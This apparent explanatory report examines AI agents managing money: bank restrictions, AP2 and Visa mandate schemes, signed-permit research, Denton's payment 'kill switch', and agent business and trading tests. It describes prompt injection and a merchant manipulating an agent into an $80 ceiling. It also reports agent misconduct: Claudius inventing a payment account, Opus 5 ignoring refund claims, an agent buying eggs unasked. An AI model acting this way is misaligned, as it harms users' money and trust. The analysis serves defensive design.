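Bank customers who use AI agents have usually chosen them, so the banks' case for keeping a person in charge is mainly about security. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that letting in outside agents was too risky for clients and the bank. Hong (2026), in *You don't want rogue agents*, reports that the bank blocks agents it detects logging in with customers' credentials. The bank still allows read-only data sharing through open-banking providers such as Plaid, but it has set no date for letting agents act on accounts directly, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

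Other firms announced similar policies the same week. Citi's ban on logins by outside agents also covers agents that "transact directly within our digital banking platforms", according to a 16 October statement quoted in National Law Review (2026). That day Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm was blocking unauthorised agents, including Muse. Schwab is developing connections that would let agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money, according to International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

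Bank of America also restricted agents' access. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, IBTimes UK reports. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from its platforms, according to unnamed sources. Wells Fargo instead let customers use agents at their own risk under new terms.

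The banks object most to customers sharing their passwords with AI agents. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained* reports that Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's finance chief, called the practice insecure and warned that an agent with a customer's login might do things the customer did not intend. National Law Review notes that such an agent leaves no separate audit trail. If $900 leaves an account and the customer denies sending it, the bank's records may show only that somebody used the customer's login.

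Wurster gives a broader reason in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*, saying Schwab wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication, or checking who is logging in, is a security matter. Control over the experience is also a commercial aim, because a customer who deals only with Muse may never see Schwab's own products.

Moynihan's condition is the closest to Brown's position because it concerns who makes the decision rather than whose software prepares it. Customers appear to want a similar condition. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking, but that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

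### How much evidence there was of rogue agents

The 22 October reports that Sacks answered began with the news site Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, relied on unnamed sources for the claims about call centres and agents acting on their own. Customers had generally shared their logins, so the access was "unauthorized" mainly because the banks had not approved it. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms.

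Gulf News reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that banks were blocking AI agents. It found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.

The sources also gave different impressions of how well banks can spot agents. Mills's sources said many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. Both could be true, because a bank may recognise software by its behaviour without knowing what the customer asked it to do.

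The problem at Schwab was small. National Law Review puts the blocked attempts at 10 to 20 a week, PYMNTS reports dozens, and Wurster said there were "not many". Hong cites a more serious incident, in which three open-source AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. But criminals were using those agents, so a ban on customers' own assistants would not have stopped them.

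The banks were therefore acting on what customers' agents might do rather than on established losses. A mistaken transfer can be hard to recover, so imposing a temporary block without waiting for losses is reasonable, but a permanent one would need better evidence.

### Security and deposits

Banks' reliance on cheap deposits gives them a second reason to keep agents out. Barnum told analysts that agents were largely an extension of challenges banks already faced from competition for deposits and from financial technology companies with better digital services. JPMorgan had also moved to charge Plaid and similar companies for access to customer data. The Paypers notes that both disputes set the bank's security concerns against technology firms' demands for access.

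The motive matters less than whether each restriction fits the risk it is supposed to reduce. If the risk is that an agent will move money without permission, the bank could require the customer to approve every transfer in the bank's app. JPMorgan's policy goes further and bars outside agents from sending money even when the customer would approve the payment.

Hong reports that the German online bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers can place trades by typing instructions to the assistant, but they have to approve each trade, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money. An American bank would address much of the suspicion about its motives if it offered a similar connection for transfers to rival banks, with the customer approving each one.

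The banks can reply that they need time to build such connections safely. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents, and Dimon told analysts that he was "not against agents or for agents". In ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), Theo Wasserberg of the financial technology company Embat calls the banks' caution a necessary first stage. He compares it with financial services inside other companies' apps, where access was limited at first and widened as trust grew. The comparison is plausible, but without a published timetable customers cannot tell whether the restrictions are temporary.

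### When nobody can check the work

Brown's distinction between operational and discretionary work is easy to apply when software adds up school fees, but harder when it selects the information a trustee uses to make a decision. An employee of a trust company might use a program to sort 60 requests for money by urgency. If she has time to read only 30 that day and the program ranks a child's dental treatment 45th, the ranking delays the payment, even though nobody gave the program authority over the treatment.

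A similar problem affects flagging anomalies for a person to review, one of the tasks that Hull & Hull considers suitable for AI. If the software flags five payments out of 300, a busy estate trustee will look at only those five, in effect letting the software decide that the other 295 are in order.

Brown warns that excessive reliance on AI could create a "super-trustee" that distorts human decisions, much as Li fears a dominant AI director would. Brown tells trustees to cross-check what the software suggests. But a trustee who checks everything saves little time, and if the system is opaque, she may be unable to follow the reasoning behind a recommendation.

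A trustee does not always need to follow the software's reasoning. She cannot observe a stockbroker's thinking either, so she judges the broker by reports and results. She can compare the software's account totals with bank statements, and its list of tax deadlines with the tax authority's. This suggests a more practical division of work, in which software handles tasks whose results a person can check against an independent record. There is no such record for how urgent a request is, so if software ranked requests by urgency, a person would still read all of them or at least a random sample of the low-ranked ones.

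A small sample can miss a serious fault. If the program wrongly gives a low rank to 5% of a large number of requests, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of these mistakes, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. Even then, the trustee has to recognise the mistake when she reads it, and people do not always carefully read what they approve.

Keeping a person in charge also costs money, though the grandmother's $200,000 trust may need only a few real decisions a year. If a professional trustee spent five hours on them at $200 an hour, and software did the rest for $500, the total would be $1,500, or 0.75% of the trust. A trust company charging $5,000 would take 2.5%. If the trustee had to spend another 18 hours checking the software's accounts and forms, the total would rise to $5,100, slightly more than the trust company's fee.

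## The case for limited authority enforced outside the AI

People who favour limited authority would let an agent pay without asking each time. They don't need to trust the agent as long as a system it cannot alter blocks any payment its principal has not allowed. Suppose a customer tells her agent never to spend more than $200, and a forged invoice arrives for $900. If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, a prompt injection in the invoice may override it. If her bank's software enforces the limit, the payment fails even if the invoice misleads the agent.

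A person still decides which payments to allow, but she decides in advance for a whole class of them. Her protection is only as good as the limits she sets and the software that enforces them.

### A signed mandate in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for recording and checking such limits across different companies' software. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure login. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), the first version mainly covered purchases that a user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away.

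AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a wallet company, holds the user's payment details, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The user gives consent on a screen called the "trusted surface", which may not run on a language model. Every check must run in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

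AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the purchase of a pair of gold sneakers as its example, including the case where the agent buys them while the user is away.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable item and merchant. The payment mandate names the same merchant and sets a ceiling of $200.
2. The trusted surface displays these terms. The user confirms them, for instance with a face scan, and the surface signs both mandates with a cryptographic key, so that any later change to the text is detectable. The mandates also identify the agent's own key, which stops another agent from using them. In the sample they expire after an hour.
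3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a statement of what it is selling.
4. The agent completes a "closed" version of each mandate, giving the exact purchase, payee, card and amount, which is $199. It signs these with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee and the amount against the open payment mandate. Only then does it release a payment token. The card network may make the same check.
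6. The merchant compares the checkout mandates with the cart and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

When the user is present, she approves the final cart herself, so no open mandates are needed. A merchant that cannot tell whether a cart meets the user's conditions can send the purchase back for her approval. Guides to the first version, including one from PayPal, use the older names "intent mandate" for conditions approved in advance and "cart mandate" for a cart approved on the spot.

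AP2's *Payment Mandate* page lists further limits users can set, including a total budget, a range of dates and the number of times the agent may pay. Another company must check these limits before the agent can get a payment token, so an agent tricked by a forged web page into trying to pay $900 for the sneakers would not get one.

AP2 lets the company that supplies the agent sign for the user with the company's own key, after showing her the terms in its app. The language model still can't raise the limit, but the merchant and the credential provider have to trust the company's other software. A user who worries about the company's motives gets less protection this way than if her own phone held the key.

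Enforcing a total budget also depends on good record-keeping, because a signed document cannot show how much the agent has already spent. Whoever checks the budget must add up the earlier payments. Programs can also misread a limit's units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but an example on the same page gives it as 100.50. A program that mistook cents for dollars would read a $200 limit, recorded as 20000, as $20,000.

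AP2 has been little tested in everyday use. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues classed it as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation, and Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test. Merchants also have to support it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a wider standard for online shopping, the *AP2 Mandates* extension switches on only when both the business and the shopping platform have declared support.

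### Visa's scheme

Visa takes a similar approach with its Intelligent Commerce platform, which it describes as combining network-level controls with purchase instructions that the customer approves. The agent receives its own token for the customer's card, and the customer authenticates each instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on her device. According to the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payments company that Visa owns, the agent must provide the instruction's identification number to obtain the card token, and it reports back after paying. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* guide says that recording the customer's intent makes it possible to verify that the agent is following her instruction.

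Customers can set spending limits, choose merchant categories and require real-time approval for certain purchases, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card*. American Express's connection to Muse offers similar controls.

Visa's scheme is easier to introduce than AP2 because merchants don't have to change anything. The agent enters the token in a shop's ordinary guest checkout, as a person would enter a card number. But the card network usually cannot see which items are being bought. A $100 limit at grocery shops would block a $900 television but not $100 of the wrong food. Under AP2, the merchant compares the cart with a list of acceptable items, so it could catch that mistake if the user had made the list specific enough.

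### What each limit costs in usefulness

AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time for its task. An hour is enough to buy sneakers that are in stock. A mandate to buy them once the price drops below $100 might have to stay valid for months, and anyone who gained control of the agent could misuse the mandate during that time.

A spending cap involves a similar compromise. If a customer's electricity bill is usually about $180, a cap of $200 limits any single loss to that amount, but a $215 bill in January will go unpaid until she notices the agent's request for help. Raising the cap to $300 would let the agent pay that bill, but it would also let a $100 overcharge go through without her seeing it.

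Recipient lists work best when the agent has few places to send money. If a customer's bank lets her agent transfer money only between her own checking and savings accounts, the agent cannot send it to a thief. The worst it can do is leave too little in checking on the day her rent is due. For this task, limited authority gives her nearly all the benefit of full autonomy with a small fraction of the risk.

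The same list would prevent the agent from paying anyone new, such as an emergency plumber. Adding payees can also raise the total at risk without changing any individual limit. Three payees with separate limits of $200 allow $600 of spending, and a fourth raises that to $800. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee to an agent's list. A single entry may also cover thousands of sellers if it names an online marketplace.

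An owner of crypto assets can split control among several keys. Her wallet might require two keys out of three, with one held by the agent, one on her phone and one kept by her lawyer as a backup. A manipulated agent could not move the money by itself. But the owner would have to approve every transfer, which is work she wanted the agent to do for her. She could give the second key to software that signs automatically for anything under $200, though this would turn the split key into an ordinary spending cap. If she and the lawyer both lost their keys, nobody could move the money.

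Expiring permissions are awkward in a trust because the grandmother cannot renew a mandate after she dies, so her son would have to renew it as trustee. Each summer he might sign a mandate that lets the agent pay a named school up to $15,000 before the following June. He would still decide whether to fund another year, and the agent would handle the invoices.

### A valid signature can permit too much

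A signed limit protects the user only if the signed document means what she thinks it means. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in crypto wallets. In one example, a buyer agrees to pay at most 25 USDC, a crypto token worth about $25, for a coffee subscription by Friday. Her wallet asks her to sign a "permit" that shows the right shop, amount and deadline. But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Once someone has submitted it, whoever controls the shop's key can take the 25 USDC at any time and send it to any address.

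The researchers compare what the buyer approved with everything that someone holding the signed object could do. Let Y be the payees she approved, K the most she agreed to pay in total, and t₀ to t₁ the period in which she agreed to pay it. Then let R be all the recipients that a holder could pay, A the most that could leave the wallet in total, and f and l the first and last moments at which money could move. The signed object stays within her approval only if

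R ⊆ Y, A ≤ K, t₀ ≤ f and l ≤ t₁.

She must have approved every recipient, the possible payments must not add up to more than her total, and none may happen outside her dates. If the recipient is unrestricted, a thief can name himself. If there is no limit on the total, he can take more than she agreed to, and if there is no limit on the dates, he can wait until she has forgotten about the payment. You et al. prove that each of the three bounds is necessary when the wallet holds more than the approved total. Under the paper's assumptions, the three together are enough if the signed object also specifies the right token and blockchain.

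The same reasoning applies to an ordinary bill. Suppose a customer owes her electricity company $200 and wants the agent to pay it once within the next seven days. The most that could leave her account depends on what she signs.

| What she signs | Most that could leave the account |
|---|---|
| One payment of up to $200 within seven days | $200 |
| A second identical authorisation, because the first attempt seemed to fail | $400 |
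| Up to $200 a day for seven days | $1,400 |
| An unlimited allowance | The whole balance |

A repeating limit authorises a total of A = p × n, where p is the limit per period and n is the number of periods the authorisation covers. With p = $200 and n = 7, the customer has authorised $1,400 to settle a $200 bill, so another $1,200 could be withdrawn after the company has been paid. If the daily limit resets at midnight and the authorisation runs from noon to noon, it covers parts of eight calendar days and the total rises to $1,600. A screen that displays "$200 per day" would be accurate but could still mislead her. A total budget of $200 would prevent the extra withdrawals, and AP2 lets her set one.

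To test whether existing checks catch such problems, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects and attacked them with almost 63,000 test programs. For 1,680 of the objects, a program moved money in a way the buyer had not approved. They then tried two common safeguards, comparing the displayed details and expiry date with the buyer's approval and allowing only known addresses, but 265 of the 1,680 unsafe objects passed both. One was a permit for 285.09 USDC, which let the test attacker take the full amount 30 days after the buyer's approval had expired. Simulating the intended payment before signing missed half of the unsafe objects, because a simulation follows only one of the ways someone could use the signature.

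The results for x402 are more troubling for outside enforcement. The service that verifies an x402 payment compares it with the merchant's payment request. When the merchant wrote that request to match the unsafe object, the check accepted 690 of the 780 unsafe objects to which it applied. When the researchers based the request on the buyer's approval, it accepted 120. A check outside the model gives the buyer little protection if it compares the payment with the merchant's own request.

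The researchers' own program, Closure, rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted all 450 safe ones. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because they wrote both the program and most of the attacks. However, a separate testing tool that composed its own attacks also found no violation in anything Closure had accepted. The researchers also chose which faults to include, so the figures don't show how often real wallets sign unsafe objects. The study did not cover card payments, which a bank can still decline after the customer approves them.

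### What happens before the user signs

Aviv and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, when the agent is gathering information for a mandate. AP2's signatures reveal changes made after signing, but they cannot show whether the product descriptions, messages and search results the agent relied on were trustworthy. The analysis lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one of the five ways a company might set up the system.

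In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and an agent with a weakened approval rule accepts this. The user approves the $80 ceiling, which is described as room for checkout costs. The merchant then charges $80, which is within the signed limit, and all the signatures are valid.

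The researchers scored each threat as though the company had no defences, and ran their demonstrations on a system they had built. The ratings therefore help developers decide what to fix first but don't measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. Many of the proposed repairs rely on ordinary software outside the model. For the camera, the approval screen would show the exact maximum and reject any figure above the user's original limit.

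That repair works only if the screen has the user's $50 limit as she gave it, not as the agent rewrote it. If she types the amount into a box, the software can compare $80 with $50. If she only mentions it in conversation, a language model has to extract it and could make a mistake before the software has a limit to enforce.

### Payment systems as a checkpoint for AI agents

AP2 and Visa's scheme enforce the principal's wishes. In a 2025 post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton suggested that public authorities could also use payment systems to enforce their wishes. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations division and wrote the post for the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, where authors give their own views.

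Money greatly extends what an AI agent can do. It can pay people for work it can't do itself, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it hired someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It could also rent computers to run copies of itself. Most payments pass through a small number of banks and card networks, which already monitor and block payments to enforce sanctions and prevent money laundering. Denton argues that cutting off an agent's access to these companies could serve as a "kill switch" for software that has no single physical off switch.

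Denton lists several possible rules. Authorities could require people to register wallets that agents control, cap what those wallets may spend or restrict what they may buy. Payment companies could impose stricter controls on the software connections that agents use, and report unusual activity. In a high-risk situation, authorities could use powers prepared in advance to refuse agents service. He stresses that all these measures are reversible, so governments could relax them if agents proved less dangerous than feared.

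Crypto is the obvious way around such a checkpoint. Denton replies that most important economic activity still involves the regulated financial system, and that an agent generally has to use an exchange to turn crypto into ordinary money. This is a good answer if the agent needs to buy things priced in ordinary money, but a weaker one if it earns crypto and spends it on computing services through x402, because it may never need an exchange.

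The checkpoint also has to recognise agents. Registration would identify a wallet set up for an agent, but not an agent that logs in with its user's password. Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" also seems too strong. The agents that criminals allegedly used to steal card records did their damage by breaking into computers, which does not require paying anyone.

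Denton wants to apply special rules only to agents, so that people keep their own financial freedom. That will be harder if many people do their everyday shopping through agents, because limiting what an agent may buy would then limit its user too. Spending caps and registration seem easier to justify than controlling individual purchases, since they reduce the possible damage without having officials decide what people should buy.

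### When a bad payment obeys every rule

Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. The price included a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip. A mandate to spend up to $50 on groceries at that shop would have allowed the purchase. The journalist could have capped the price of eggs, but few people would think to do that before seeing such a bill.

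Small losses can continue for a long time under a sensible spending cap. An agent that overpays by $15 on each weekly grocery order costs its user $780 a year without ever reaching a $150 limit. Such losses may not be accidental, since research by Louck, Dvir and Stulman, cited by You and colleagues, shows that an agent can manipulate a shopping cart within the limits its user approved.

Users can add rules to catch more of these cases. For example, the bank might hold payment of any electricity bill at least 30% higher than the one for the same month last year. This would catch some meter-reading errors, but it would also delay payment of a correct bill after an unusually cold month, and somebody would have to investigate each held payment. As users add rules, they spend more time writing exceptions and answering questions, until it would be quicker to approve the payments themselves.

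A trust shows the limit of this approach more clearly. Suppose the grandmother's trust allows up to $20,000 a year for education or medical care, and her son writes that limit into a mandate naming a university and a hospital. One grandchild's $20,000 tuition bill arrives on Monday, and the agent pays it. On Thursday the other grandchild needs a $12,000 operation, and the payment system refuses because the year's money has gone. The checks worked as designed, but a trustee who knew about the operation might have paid part of the tuition and kept $12,000 back.

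The son could reserve $12,000 for medical care in next year's mandate, but he would have to decide how much to allot to each need before knowing what either grandchild will require. Limits are most useful when every payment they permit would be acceptable, as with transfers between a customer's own accounts. When they permit both a good decision and a bad one, the payment system will process either, so somebody still has to choose between them.

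## How reliably AI agents handle money

Spending caps and lists of approved payees limit how much an agent can lose, but the risk also depends on how often it makes mistakes when nobody is trying to trick it. Researchers have studied this mostly by letting agents run small businesses, because a shop requires hundreds of linked decisions about money and its final balance is easy to measure. Paying a household's bills is simpler, but mistakes come out of the household's savings.

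### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, created the best-known of these simulations. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each task was easy, but the agents often got worse at them over a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human participant. In its worst run, though, it sold nothing and finished with $476 of its original $500.

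Those results come from a test that Andon Labs has since replaced with a harder one. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average final balance over five runs, and Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

In a 2026 version of the vending machine test where models compete with each other, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 18% of the $63,000 estimated for a human. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an estimate, not a test result, and because rival machines take some of the sales. Opus 5 also ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, so some of its balance may have been money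 it owed to customers.

Newer models do not always handle money better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, although it behaved more honestly. An agent that switches to a new model could therefore handle a customer's money worse than it did before.

An average of five runs also reveals little about rare failures. If a model ruins its business in one run in 20, there is a 77% chance that none of the five runs will show the problem.

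### Comparing agents with ordinary software

For many financial tasks, the alternative to an AI agent is a simple program, such as a standing order, rather than a person. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. Each of five AI agents managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan (between $5,000 and $6,000). The machines were in places such as factories, campuses and housing blocks, where customers wanted different things. Each agent chose from 1,372 products, set prices and ordered stock, which took three days to reach a shared warehouse.

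The agent also had to send staff to restock the machines, at 35 yuan per machine for each day they visited. In the real sales records behind the simulation, a machine sold about 12 items a day, so daily visits would cost roughly 3 yuan per item sold. Rent on the 20 machines added 14,400 yuan over the run, more than a third of the starting cash. An agent that waited too long had empty shelves, and one that ordered too much paid for storage and risked a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired item it sold.

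The final score N was the agent's cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock:

N = B + Σ cₖhₖ

Here B is the cash, cₖ is what one unit of product k cost, and hₖ is the number of units left. Buying 500 yuan of drinks leaves N unchanged, because the cash becomes stock of the same value. Selling them at a profit raises N, and letting them expire lowers it. The score overstates the performance of an agent that ends with a large stock of snacks nobody wants, because they count at full cost until they expire.

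Four of the five agents did worse than a conventional program that managed stock by fixed rules. The group included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the result was not due to outdated models. The agents had trouble working out which actions were possible, tied up too much money in stock, and often failed to use past sales figures to plan better. When they improved one part of the business, the cost of extra stock or visits often cancelled the gain. Shi and colleagues also found that the models ranked differently once running costs were included.

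The researchers tested the simulation's model of customer demand against eight weeks of sales from 67 real machines. The model's prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the true figure, but its errors for individual machines and weeks added up to 47% of sales. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each machine would keep selling at its recent average, had an error of 56%. The researchers did not check how customers respond to price changes, so AutoVend is better evidence about managing stock than about setting prices.

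A household paying the same rent every month needs a language model even less than a vending business does. The agent becomes useful when a bill is unusual or arrives as a letter that ordinary software cannot interpret. A sensible design would pay the rent by standing order and give the agent only these exceptions, but it is also most likely to make mistakes on them.

### Shops with real customers

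In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It lost money partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

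Spending limits do not protect against errors like the invented account. They cap the money leaving the shop's account, but an agent can still send customers to the wrong place to pay. A landlord who used an agent to issue rent demands would face the same problem.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a move to newer models and an expansion to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Claudius also received software for keeping track of customers. Weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the business's profits to the new models and tools, but adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

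IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and division of work all changed together, so it is hard to tell which change helped most. If better software produced most of the improvement, a household that installed the newest model without that software could not expect the same results. Anthropic also did not have a person run a similar shop for comparison, so a profitable week does not show that Claudius was better than a human manager, or even worth what it cost to run.

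These businesses were small. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it had installed seven real machines, which had taken more than $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 each before the cost of stock. Its staff also helped with ordering and restocking when an agent asked. The experiments show that agents can keep a small shop going with this kind of help, but mistakes that do little harm there would be much more serious in an account that holds someone's inheritance.

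### Trading with real money

Trading tests are harder to interpret because a lucky agent can make money with a bad strategy. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto perpetual futures in a competition called Alpha Arena. These contracts follow the price of a crypto asset and let a trader bet with borrowed money. By the end of the first season in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while the other four had lost between 31% and 63%. The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,000.

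All six models received the same market data and instructions, which made the contest fairer than comparing separate products. But each traded only one account, for less than three weeks, and no human traders competed under the same rules. If each model had had a 50% chance of making a profit, there would still have been an 89% chance that at least two did. Qwen3 Max's gain is therefore weak evidence that it could trade well, while the heavy losses are stronger evidence that the models took too much risk.

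Fees make it hard to profit from frequent trading in any market. Suppose an exchange charges 0.05% of the amount traded, and an agent borrows enough to trade ten times its own money. Opening and closing one position then costs 1% of the agent's own money. After 20 such trades, it would need to have earned roughly 20% before fees to break even. A strategy that looks profitable in a test without fees can easily lose money in a real account.

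A strategy also has to work in more than one market period. An agent that always bets on rising prices will look skilled in a month when they rise. Nof1 ran its next season later in 2025 and switched to US stocks, so both the period and the market changed. A better test would keep the model and its instructions fixed, repeat the contest through rising and falling markets, and compare the results after fees with buying and holding the same assets. It is also hard to test a language model's strategy on old prices, because its training data may include news of what happened next.

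The Alpha Arena results are weak evidence of how well savings agents move idle cash between accounts. A trader has to predict prices, but a savings agent can look up interest rates before it moves any money, so an agent that trades badly could still manage savings adequately.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

The best-documented large mistake by an agent with its own money happened in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with the OpenClaw framework and gave it a crypto wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to make no mistakes and to use the social network X to document its progress towards $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash focused on giving the agent a personality and desires rather than restrictions.

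Strangers soon created a crypto token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. Lobstar Wilde began giving small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. On 22 February, a user posted that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, worth about $310, for treatment. The request was probably a joke, but the agent decided to send him roughly that amount in its own token. It instead sent him all the tokens it had, more than 52 million.

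According to SolanaFloor's summary of Pash's explanation, an earlier session had crashed because the name of one of the agent's tools was too long. The crash stopped the software from saving a summary of the conversation. When Pash restarted the agent, it still had its written notes and personality files, but it had lost the record of how many tokens were already in the wallet. It bought a small amount to give away, checked the balance and found about 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it.

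BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) instead presents a misplaced decimal point as the cause, and HodlFM (2026) credits a similar theory to another X user. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he could examine the agent's files and because it accounts for the exact amount sent. The error he describes could easily happen elsewhere. For example, a household's agent might restart after a crash, find $10,000 in a checking account and mistake it for a refund it was supposed to pass on.

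Reports of the amount transferred range from $250,000 to about $450,000. The lower figure comes from the agent's own post, which mentions "a quarter million dollars" (quoted in ForkLog, 2026). SolanaFloor and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) both give $441,000. Both figures are for the same 52.4 million tokens, whose price was changing quickly. The lower figure implies about half a cent per token, and $441,000 implies a little over 0.8 cents.

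The agent gave away tokens with a quoted value of between $250,000 and $450,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but received only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so large a sale. Anyone else who needed to sell them that day would have received about the same.

Pash's own loss is harder to calculate. The tokens had been a gift, and the transfer did not include most of his original deposit. The publicity also increased trading in the token, which generated fees for the agent's wallet, and by the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000. A family whose agent emptied its savings account could not expect to recover the money this way.

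A wallet limit of 100,000 tokens per transfer would have stopped the payment even though the agent had misunderstood its balance. The agent had been told to make no mistakes, but that instruction gave it no way to detect the error.

### A small error rate over a year

Suppose an agent makes 30 payments a month for a household and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That is 99.5% accuracy, which sounds very good. Over a year it makes 360 payments, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

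1 − 0.995³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

If the agent got 0.5% of payments wrong, the household would have an average of 1.8 errors a year. To cut the chance of any error in a year to 5%, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 7,000 payments. The 0.5% is an illustrative assumption, because the business tests measure profit rather than the share of payments that were correct.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads the electricity company's new bill in March may misread it again in April. If the average number of errors stayed the same, fewer households would have an error in a given year, but those that did would have several instead of one.

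Most errors would be cheap. Suppose a household has $10,000 in its account. Out of every 100 errors, 99 cost $20 each, perhaps for a late fee, and one sends all the money the agent can access to the wrong person.

| | $1,000 cap on each payment | Access to the whole balance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a typical error | $20 | $20 |
| Cost of the worst single error | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of at least one such error in a year | 1.8% | 1.8% |
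| Average loss per year | $54 | $216 |

The cap limits the loss from a serious mistake but does not make the agent more accurate. Such mistakes are rare, so in most years the household would not notice a difference. The cap works less well if the agent repeats a mistake, since ten wrong payments of $1,000 would still empty the account.

### When the average customer gains

A savings agent could leave customers better off on average while emptying a few of their accounts. If agents earn 1,000 households an extra $360 each per year, but make the errors in the table and can reach the whole balance, the average household still gains $144. About 18 households, however, lose all $10,000. Capping payments to other people at $1,000 raises the average gain to $306 and limits the loss for those 18 households to $1,000 each.

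The first service could truthfully advertise that its customers were better off on average, but that would matter little to a customer who could no longer pay her rent. Averages are more useful to a large company, which can cover one customer's loss with the gains of many others, than to a family with only one savings account.

Rare errors are also hard to find in advance. In this example the agent makes a serious error once in 20,000 payments. A developer who tested it on 1,000 payments would have a 95% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 20,000, the developer would need about 60,000 payments in a row without a serious error. A household making 360 payments a year would need more than 160 years to make that many.

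Only a bank, a card network or an agent's developer sees enough payments to measure how often agents make wrong ones. The most useful figures these companies could publish are the number of wrong payments per 100,000, the amount of each, and how much the customer got back. A developer that changed its model would have to start counting again, or at least check that the old results still applied. Andon Labs' experience with Opus 4.8 is a good reason not to assume they do.

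### Many agents making the same mistake

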